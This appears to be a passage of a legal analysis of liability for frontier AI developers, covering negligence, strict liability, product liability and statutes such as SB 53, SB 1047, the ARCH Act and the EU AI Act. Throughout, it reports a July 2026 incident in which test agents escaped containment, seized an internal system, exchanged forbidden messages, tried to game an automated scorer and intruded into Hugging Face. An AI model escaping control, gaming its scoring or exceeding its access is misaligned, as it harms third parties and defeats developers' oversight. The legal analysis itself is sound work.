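Civil courts often define recklessness more broadly. The Supreme Court explained in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994) that civil law generally counts a risk "so obvious that it should be known", whereas criminal law usually requires the defendant to have been aware of the risk. Birch might therefore be reckless in a civil suit even if nobody there thought about the danger. Under the American Law Institute's summary of accident law, the burden of taking the precaution must also be so small, compared with the risk, that omitting it shows indifference. A jury can judge this without knowing what other developers do.

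Gross negligence is serious carelessness that doesn't require awareness of the risk. California courts define it as "want of even scant care" or "an extreme departure from the ordinary standard of conduct". An extreme departure is as hard to measure as a gross deviation, but a developer that didn't monitor its agents at all would fail to show even scant care.

A finding of gross negligence can override a contract that limits liability. In 2007 California's supreme court heard the case of a girl with disabilities who had drowned at a city-run summer camp. Her mother had signed a form releasing the city from liability for negligence, but the court held that such a form generally can't exclude liability for gross negligence. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's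 mistakes. In California, that clause would probably not protect the provider if it had been grossly negligent.

Punitive damages are extra money that a court awards to punish the defendant. California allows them for, among other things, despicable conduct in "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. The plaintiff must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have been personally at fault or have approved the conduct. An on-call engineer's decision to let a test continue would not be enough unless one of them had authorised it or approved it afterwards.

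Punitive damages can be very large. The Florida verdict against Tesla included about $200 million of them. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, a jury found Exxon reckless and awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, which the courts eventually cut to about $500 million. The plaintiffs had evidence that Exxon's managers knew the captain was drinking again and left him in command. That knowledge is far more specific than knowing that oil tankers are dangerous.

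### Crimes that could apply

*California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* (The San Francisco Standard, 2025) quotes California's attorney general as saying that "all criminal laws apply" to AI companies. He also said, about how OpenAI should make ChatGPT safer, "We leave it to them for the how".

Reckless endangerment is the crime that best fits a near miss. In states that follow the Model Penal Code, it is a crime to recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. A developer whose agents almost shut down a hospital's systems could be guilty of it, but not one whose agents copied software, because nobody's life was at risk. But California, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has no general offence of reckless endangerment.

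A company can be guilty of manslaughter through bad maintenance, but only if someone dies, and the criminal penalty can be trivial for a large firm. In 2018 a worn hook broke on an old transmission tower belonging to the power company PG&E, and the resulting fire destroyed the town of Paradise, California. PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. Its fine was about $3.5 million, and prosecutors charged none of its executives.

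Executives face more legal risk from offences that don't require awareness. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse, though he had told subordinates to deal with the problem. Under federal food law, it was enough that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. Prosecutors can bring such a case only where a statute makes the condition itself an offence, as food law does with a dirty warehouse. No comparable federal statute covers a badly contained AI test.

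The economist Dean Baker, in Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them*, thinks state prosecutors have the laws they need. He imagines an AI system getting into a city's traffic controls and causing fatal crashes, and a manslaughter charge would be conceivable in that case. But Baker compares reckless AI development to drunk driving, and nobody has set an equivalent of the legal blood alcohol limit for AI development. A driver over that limit is guilty even if he was driving perfectly well.

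### The Hawley–Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026 Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would make some careless AI development a crime. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the AI Agent Accountability Act has separate rules for those who run agents and those who build them. Someone who knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage would be liable under the federal hacking statute. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy said that executives would have to develop AI responsibly or "face prison time".

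Hawley says his plan targets companies that design agents "in a reckless fashion", but "had reason to know" is the language of negligence. That wording would remove Birch's advantage, because a company that doesn't test still has reason to know what a frontier model can do. The rule for those who run agents is less clear, because in MeriTalk's summary the agent acts "recklessly", and software can't consciously disregard anything. Prosecutors would still have to show that a developer's safeguards weren't "reasonable", so the bill would create a new crime without saying how much care is enough to avoid it.

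### The Illinois shield

An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would have used a recklessness standard to protect developers. It provided that a frontier developer "shall not be held liable" for critical harms that it did not "intentionally or recklessly cause". The developer also had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release and publish a report on its safety assessments.

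A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either by helping someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it.

The bill didn't define "recklessly". Illinois's criminal code has a definition close to the Model Penal Code's, and a court might have applied it. A court that used the broader civil meaning instead would have denied the shield to more developers.

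*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill, arguing that it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. OpenAI also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law usually holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible" because it offered near-total protection in return for very little.

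A supporter could answer that liability does little to prevent the worst disasters. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the threat of damages can't deter a company beyond what it can pay. But the largest developers could pay $1 billion, the level of damages at which the shield would have started.

The threshold also meant that a developer whose carelessness seriously injured 99 people could have been liable to all of them, but could have owed nothing if it had injured 100. The shield would have favored developers that knew less about their systems' dangers, because the bill required a summary of how the developer tested for critical harms but didn't say how thorough the tests had to be. Birch could have kept its protection by publishing and following an undemanding protocol, while Alder's more thorough tests might have produced the evidence that made it lose the shield.

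The Illinois Senate never voted on SB 3444. It extended the committee deadline three times and then, on 22 May 2026, sent the bill back to the committee that assigns bills, where it stalled (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). In July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315, which requires independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

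## Should developers pay for harm even when they were careful?

To find a developer negligent or reckless, a court has to decide how careful the developer should have been, and nobody has settled that. Under strict liability the court can skip this question, because the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. The victim still has to prove that the developer's activity caused a loss the law compensates. American law already applies strict liability to a few dangerous activities, and some scholars and campaigners want to add frontier AI.

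### From reservoirs to AI models

The rule goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). In 1860 John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and didn't seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Rylands hadn't known about the shafts and hadn't been careless himself, but the House of Lords made him pay. A judge in the court below had reasoned that anyone who brings onto his land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it there at his own risk. The Lords limited this to "non-natural" uses of land.

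An AI agent that gets out of a test environment fits that description well. But English courts have since limited the rule to extraordinary uses of land and foreseeable kinds of damage, and Australia's High Court absorbed it into negligence in 1994.

American courts kept a broader version for "abnormally dangerous" activities. To identify them, judges often use the *Restatement of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of accident law. Section 520 of the second edition lists six factors: how likely the activity is to harm people or property, how great the harm is likely to be, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how uncommon the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

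The likelihood of harm has been easier to show since July 2026, because several developers have disclosed intrusions by their models. But the models mostly copied data, and this factor concerns harm to people, land and belongings. Estimates of how great the harm will be depend on disasters that haven't happened, and experts disagree widely about those.

Weil relies most on the argument that reasonable care did not eliminate the risk. He argues that OpenAI's precautions were not obviously careless, and the agents got out anyway. In 1990, a federal appeal court refused to hold a chemical manufacturer strictly liable for a toxic leak from a railway tank car near Chicago, because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak and negligence law was therefore enough. OpenAI could make the same argument if better monitoring would have stopped the agents, as Hugging Face could plausibly argue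 in a negligence case. A plaintiff who claims both negligence and strict liability has to show that a serious risk would have remained even with good monitoring.

Whether frontier AI is uncommon depends on whether the court looks at training the models, which a handful of companies do, or using them, which hundreds of millions of people do. Location hardly matters, since an AI agent in Nevada can reach a server in Paris as easily as one next door. The nearest equivalent to location may be whether the developer tests on machines connected to the internet.

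The last factor, value to the community, would require a judge to weigh the benefits of medical advice, software and scientific discoveries against risks that nobody can measure. Strict liability was supposed to avoid much of this weighing.

The third edition of the *Restatement* drops location and value from the test. Under its section 20, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Weil considers training and deploying frontier models clearly uncommon because they need so much computing power, which would leave only the remaining risk to argue about. But the *Restatement*'s commentary complicates his argument. It treats supplying electricity as common even if only one company in a town does it, because the wires reach nearly every building. ChatGPT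 reaches people in much the same way, but a model used only in-house is more like a private store of dynamite.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ramakrishnan makes the most detailed case against strict liability. He expects dangerous capabilities to become common as more developers build them. He also notes that courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things strictly liable, because the user does the damage, as when someone fires a gun. That reasoning would protect OpenAI in a case like the Florida State University shooting, but it would not help much with the July intrusion, because OpenAI was running those agents itself.

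### Tigers and bouncers

Weil wants courts to treat a frontier model like a wild animal. A tiger's owner pays if it bites a neighbour, however strong the cage, because nobody can make a tiger safe. Developers likewise can't verify that a model is aligned, meaning it pursues the goals they intended.

Strict liability of this kind covers only the danger that justifies it. In 1954 a Washington court rejected a strict liability claim from a mink farmer whose animals had killed their young after nearby blasting frightened them. Blasting is abnormally dangerous because of flying debris and violent vibration, and frightening mink is not part of that danger. Similarly, a developer that was strictly liable for escaped agents would not automatically have to pay when its chatbot gave bad tax advice.

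Weil's other proposal is to hold developers liable for their AI agents as employers are for their staff. A nightclub that chose and trained its bouncer well still has to pay if he breaks a customer's arm by working the door too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. If the law held AI agents to the same duties as people, OpenAI would probably be liable for the July intrusion, because the agents were pursuing the high test score it had set as their goal. But as Weil acknowledges, a model that pursued a goal of its own, picked up by accident in training, would resemble the bouncer who left his post. Since that is one of the failures safety researchers fear most, the employer rule can't replace the wild animal rule.

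Legislators in Rhode Island and New York have introduced bills that would make developers pay for some harm even when they were careful. A developer would be liable when its system did something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model was at fault. The Rhode Island bill protects people other than users. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), that bill also presumes that the AI had whatever mental state the claim requires, unless the developer proves otherwise.

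Ramakrishnan shows that comparing a model to an employee can give strange results. Suppose a user tells one of a company's models that he is suicidal, and a week later asks a different model about tall buildings nearby. The second model has no access to the first conversation, so it hasn't been careless, although the company could have linked the two conversations. The employer rule also gets around the lack of a standard only for acts such as hacking, which are plainly wrong when a person does them. If an AI misreads an X-ray, a court still has to decide how accurate the reading should have been.

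### The ARCH Act

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislatures. The stricter one is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act (Tsalidis, 2026).

Section 3 defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries count even if they accumulate over 12 months, so 100 separate suicides caused by a chatbot in a year would qualify. The bill covers developers that control a general-purpose model capable of harm on this scale and have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run, a figure legislators can change.

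Section 4 rules out the defence that the model acted autonomously. Section 5 makes developers liable for catastrophic harm regardless of fault. It also declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so judges don't have to weigh the six factors. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims can collect the full amount from any of them, and that company can then recover shares from the others. A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years.

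Section 6 exempts customers, cloud providers, universities and other outsiders from this liability, unless the developer controls them. Under section 7, victims can sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering their injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $5 million per violation, but that limit does not apply if critical infrastructure is affected. Section 7 also cancels contract terms that force victims into arbitration or make customers reimburse the developer. Section 8 preserves negligence and other claims. Under section 9, the law takes effect 90 days after enactment, unless a state picks another period.

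The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside a laboratory and they can't get it. At 100 deaths, the ARCH Act would make even a careful developer pay. The failed Illinois bill that OpenAI supported used almost the same thresholds, but would have released that developer from liability. The ARCH Act changes nothing below its thresholds, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

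The bill's drafting needs work. The clause on released weights applies to "high-capability" models, a term the bill never defines. The bill also sets penalties for each violation of section 5, which assigns liability but doesn't forbid anything.

### Product liability

American law holds manufacturers responsible for three kinds of defect. A bottle that leaves the factory cracked has a manufacturing defect, and its maker is strictly liable. A medicine sold without a needed warning has a warning defect. A product has a design defect if its design makes every unit dangerous. Most complaints about AI models are of this third kind, because every copy of a model has the same flaw.

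Manufacturers were once strictly liable for design defects too. But as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains, the American Law Institute moved in 1998 to a test that compares a design's risks with its benefits, which is much closer to negligence. California tells jurors to consider how grave and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what it would have cost. This is nearly the Hand formula, except that the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A chatbot that encourages suicide plainly fails that test, but the test is harder to apply when a chatbot attacks the computer of a bystander, who had no expectations of it.

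In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, Judge Conway ruled that the chatbot app was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The case settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

Ramakrishnan points out that product liability applies only to things a company has sold or otherwise distributed. It therefore does not cover internal tests, including the one at OpenAI in July.

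The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) argues that developers exploit courts' uncertainty about whether AI is a product. The second model bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would settle that question for frontier models. It makes every frontier model a product (section 4) and its developer the manufacturer, unless the developer proves that someone else's substantial and unforeseeable alteration caused the harm (section 5). Under section 6, distributors and business users can share liability for a defective model if they helped to cause the harm, and complying with a regulation or industry standard is not in itself a defence. The bill has no 100-death threshold. It covers harm connected with the state in any of several ways (section 8), preserves other claims and voids contractual waivers (section 9), and applies to older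 models if the harm occurs after it takes effect (section 10).

Section 7 requires courts looking for a defect to consider whether people could realistically monitor and stop the model, whether the developer's security was "reasonable", and whether its testing was "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence". Courts would still have to decide what is reasonable without an established standard, but they would have a long list of things to look for, such as testing under realistic conditions and retesting after major changes. A developer must also keep its test results for six years, and a court may draw conclusions against one that can't produce them, which would remove much of the legal advantage of not testing.

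Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue under a federal product liability law, but its test for design defects still depends on what was reasonable.

The European Union goes further with its new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software and AI and doesn't require victims to prove fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a manufacturer refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective.

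Under the EU's product liability directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, so a firm can't rely on its own ignorance. An AI developer would argue that nobody can predict everything a model will do. That defence gets weaker each time a company publishes an account of a model escaping, unless courts require knowledge of the exact flaw. Member states may also restrict the defence. Only individuals can claim under the directive, mainly for injury, damaged property or lost personal data, so a company like Hugging Face could not claim.

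### Damage larger than the company

In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell described the judgment-proof problem, in which a firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and a model that could do $200 billion of damage. With no safety programme, the risk of that damage is 2 per cent. The developer can choose between three programmes.

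| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to others | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The last column is the cost of the programme plus the chance of losing $5 billion multiplied by that amount, which is all the developer has. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one would be far better for everyone else.

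Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law does better here because a careful developer can escape liability. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer owes nothing after an accident and pays only the programme's $50 million cost, which is less than $60 million. But his argument doesn't work for the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million. The developer's expected loss with no safety programme is only $100 million, so neither rule makes the comprehensive programme worth buying.

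In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, starting before they release a model. For risks too large to insure, Weil proposes punitive damages in cases over smaller accidents. Suppose a type of test causes a $10 million accident a thousand times as often as it causes a $1 trillion disaster. Adding $1 billion in punitive damages for each small accident would make developers pay, on average, for the disaster too. But nobody knows the real ratio. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in this example they are a hundred times the compensation.

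### Innovation, stolen data and open models

Strict liability affects how much of a risky activity people do as well as how carefully they do it. A lorry driver who takes a longer, prettier route endangers more pedestrians, but no court would call him negligent for choosing it. If he had to pay for every accident, he would take that route only when it was worth the extra risk. Weil thinks negligence law also fails to cover the decision to build a dangerous model. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because courts have already accepted that a company can be negligent for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to take.

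Ramakrishnan is more worried that developers would pay for all the harm their models do while earning only part of the benefit. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused its model's information about medicine doses would make the model refuse too many honest questions. Weil and Shavell reply that governments can subsidise useful activities. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse each risky question. The ARCH Act largely avoids this problem by covering only catastrophes, though its 12-month count could still make a developer cautious about ordinary answers.

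Strict liability also doesn't guarantee compensation for purely economic losses. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that courts should apply it to AI, but concedes that it traditionally covers injury and property damage, not stolen data. Ramakrishnan would instead use negligence law to let victims recover economic losses when a model behaves much like a human criminal.

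Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make harm harder to trace. If an attacker uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer has logs, but if he runs a downloaded copy, his victims may never learn which model he used. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives developers a reason to choose the riskier kind of release, though a court can at least blame them for that choice under negligence law. Supporters of open release say that outside researchers and people defending computer systems need the models too. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The ARCH Act has no such exemption, which is arguably right because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

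### The case of early aviation

American law once treated flying much as Weil would treat AI. In 1822 a New York court made a balloonist pay for the vegetables damaged in the garden where he landed, including those trampled by the crowd that ran in after him. A model state law of 1922 made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground, and many states adopted it. In 1938 the first *Restatement* called aviation ultrahazardous, because even a well-built and well-flown aeroplane might crash.

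Most American courts returned to negligence as flying became safer and more common. Britain has had strict liability for damage on the ground since 1920. Strict liability didn't prevent aviation from growing in either country. But ground damage was a small part of the industry's costs, and governments helped early airlines by paying them to carry mail.

Product liability may have done more harm to the makers of small aircraft. American companies built almost 18,000 of them in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, when Congress barred most lawsuits over small planes more than 18 years old. The manufacturers blamed lawsuits for the decline, but recession and fuel prices had also hurt them.

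People under a flight path are in roughly the same position as Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test, while passengers are more like a chatbot's users. The history of aviation therefore supports strict liability more strongly for harm to outsiders than for harm to customers. It is little guide to catastrophes, because an aeroplane of the 1920s might destroy a house, and the aeroplane's owner could afford to insure against that.

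## Where have AI statutes drawn the line?

Strict liability determines who pays after an accident, but legislators can also set rules for developers in advance. California, New York and the European Union have passed such laws for the most powerful general-purpose models. Some provisions let the authorities judge whether a developer was careful enough, while others require the developer to state what precautions it will take and then follow them.

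The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it classified models by size and cost without considering whether anyone was using them for something dangerous. On 29 September 2025 he signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents.

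New York made the same change within a single law, the RAISE Act. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model if it determined that the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on changes with legislators. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of SB 53 and has no such ban.

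The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine them for breaches since 2 August 2026.

In the table, "operations" are the calculations a computer performs to train a model.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027) | EU AI Act, Articles 51 to 55 |
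|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | As SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue test |
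| What harm counts | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model's largely unsupervised crime | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident | As SB 53 | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society; no number |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care; be able to shut the model down; don't use or release it at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it; make no misleading statements about risk | As SB 53, with a framework "in detail" and a disclosure statement every two years | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; keep it secure |
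| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
| Who enforces | California's attorney general | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general and Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations; damages on top | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

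All four laws use computing power to identify dangerous models because a company can calculate it before anyone tests the model. The measure is crude because a better training method can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. *Article 51* therefore also lets the European Commission designate models that fall below the threshold. California's attorney general has no such power under SB 53, though a state agency must recommend updated definitions every year from 2027.

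Under SB 53, a start-up that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year must still report incidents and publish basic information about the model. But the penalties apply only to large developers, so the statute provides no fine for a start-up that reports nothing.

### Disasters and near misses

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to harm on the scale shown in the table. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

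The definition covers only harm from a single incident, so 100 suicides linked to a chatbot over a year would not count, although they would under the proposed ARCH Act. It also excludes the risk from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, such as a textbook's explanation of how antifreeze poisons the body. Falls in share prices don't count towards the $1 billion.

What a developer must report is narrower still. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

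- someone gets at a model's weights without authorisation, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to bring out that behaviour

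Only the last of these can happen without harming anyone. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 1047 would have covered many more near misses. It defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm in certain ways, such as a model acting on its own in ways no user requested, or a critical failure of the developer's controls. Airlines and pilots have reported near misses for decades because near misses are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. Frontier AI has had no catastrophes to learn from, so most of the evidence regulators could hope to collect is from near misses.

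### From reasonable care to published promises

SB 1047 would have given courts the same open standard as negligence law, and applied it before anyone was hurt. It would not have told developers how to contain a hacking test. Section 22606 listed what a court should consider: how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", and Judge Hand treated the usual practices of tug owners the same way.

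The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and "reasonable evaluation", if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Opponents feared that this would amount to a licensing system. According to another California Assembly analysis, the bill created no such system and prohibited use "only in extreme cases".

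SB 53 has neither the prohibition nor the duty of reasonable care. "Due care" appears only in its opening findings, where the California Legislature says that safety will partly depend on it. Instead, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including danger thresholds, outside assessments, the security of model weights and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The law sets almost no requirements for how good those approaches must be.

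Suppose Alder and Birch, the two imaginary companies, publish frameworks under SB 53. Alder promises to stop all hacking tests for a week whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission. Birch promises to "review such events and respond as appropriate". An agent at each company then reaches the internet without permission. Nobody is hurt, and both companies hold a meeting and resume testing the next morning.

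Alder has broken the law because it failed to comply with its own framework, while Birch has held its review and probably complied. Yet they did the same thing, and Alder had the better policy. Under SB 1047, Birch would have been in more trouble, because the attorney general could have pointed out that its protocol was worse than Alder's.

Alder could also have weakened its promise first. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification, but it has 30 days to do so. On a literal reading, Alder could change the policy, resume testing the same day and tell the public four weeks later. A court might object if the change was plainly a pretext, but the statute doesn't forbid a developer from lowering its own standards.

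The size of the penalty matters too. If a week's pause costs a company $3 million, breaking the promise and paying the maximum fine of $1 million is cheaper. SB 1047's penalties rose with the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model that took $200 million of computing, they would have reached $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one, but only if the violation had harmed people or property, involved theft or threatened public safety. The original RAISE Act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Under the EU's rules, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million.

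Breaking a promise would also embarrass Alder and help anyone suing it for negligence, but these consequences, too, fall on the company that promised more.

### The case for transparency laws

The best defence of SB 53 is that legislators don't know enough to specify what a good framework should contain. A fixed rule about test environments, for example, would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the new law a "weaker sequel", but also an attempt to put those recommendations into effect.

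Published frameworks let outsiders compare companies, and over time these comparisons could help establish the settled practice that courts now lack. If four developers promise to keep a person on duty during hacking tests and a fifth doesn't, a plaintiff suing the fifth has evidence of what careful developers do. A broken promise is also easier to prove than a lack of reasonable care, because the promise is in writing.

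Under SB 53, a company also can't publish a framework and quietly ignore it. The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. It protects employees responsible for addressing safety risks if they report violations or serious dangers to the attorney general. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

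The objection is that society may not have time to learn this way. According to a third California Assembly analysis, waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". The case for SB 53 is also weaker because the law requires so few incident reports. A law that delays setting standards until there is better evidence should collect that evidence, but SB 53's definition of an incident excludes most near misses.

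The EU AI Act goes further than SB 53. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with tools "reflecting the state of the art", to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to ensure "an adequate level" of cybersecurity, so a provider can't comply just by keeping a weak promise. But somebody has to decide what is adequate, and the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice until technical standards are ready. Article 101 lets the European Commission fine providers only for intentional or negligent breaches, so the Commission may have to decide what a careful developer would have done, much as an American court would.

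### Applying the laws to the Hugging Face intrusion

SB 53 was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision. This seems like the kind of conduct the law was meant to address. Yet OpenAI may not have had to report it, because nobody died or was injured, nobody stole a model's weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

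California could still argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls when they exchanged forbidden messages and tried to game the automated scorer. OpenAI could answer that escaping a test environment isn't deception, and that agents pursuing a test score didn't show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It might also invoke the exception for tests, but that probably doesn't help it, because ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

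If the intrusion did qualify, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it to report it. Its staff made the connection on 20 July, so the deadline would have been 4 August. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

California alleges a gap between the losses of control OpenAI has admitted and the incidents it has reported publicly. That gap alone would not show a breach of SB 53, because the law requires reports to the state, not the public, and losing control of an agent is reportable only if someone is hurt or another reporting category applies.

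OpenAI could also have violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. To prove this, the attorney general would have to point to a specific commitment, such as when to halt a test, and show that OpenAI broke it. The framework has to cover internal use, so the unreleased research model that did most of the hacking is not exempt. But the law did not require a public report on that model's risks, because developers only have to publish one when they make a model available to others.

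SB 1047 would have required more of OpenAI. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff discovered the takeover of an internal system. If this was a critical failure of controls that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, OpenAI would have had to report it to the attorney general by 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. OpenAI would have disputed that the takeover demonstrably increased that risk. A failure inside its own network is far less serious than mass casualties or $500 million of damage, though an agent able to seize control there might be able to do the same at a power company.

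It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have violated the substantive duties in SB 1047. The ban on release and use did not apply to "reasonable evaluation", so the parties would have argued about whether it was reasonable to restart the tests after three warnings. The bill also required reasonable protections against "unsafe post-training modifications", which included removing a model's safeguards, and OpenAI had switched some off for the test. But that clause was part of a cybersecurity duty, so OpenAI could have argued that it was meant to keep outsiders from tampering with a model, not to stop a company from testing one.

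In either case, the duty covered only unreasonable risks of critical harm. A developer that carelessly let agents copy a few code repositories, with no realistic risk of anything worse, would not have breached SB 1047's duty of care, although it could still be negligent under ordinary law.

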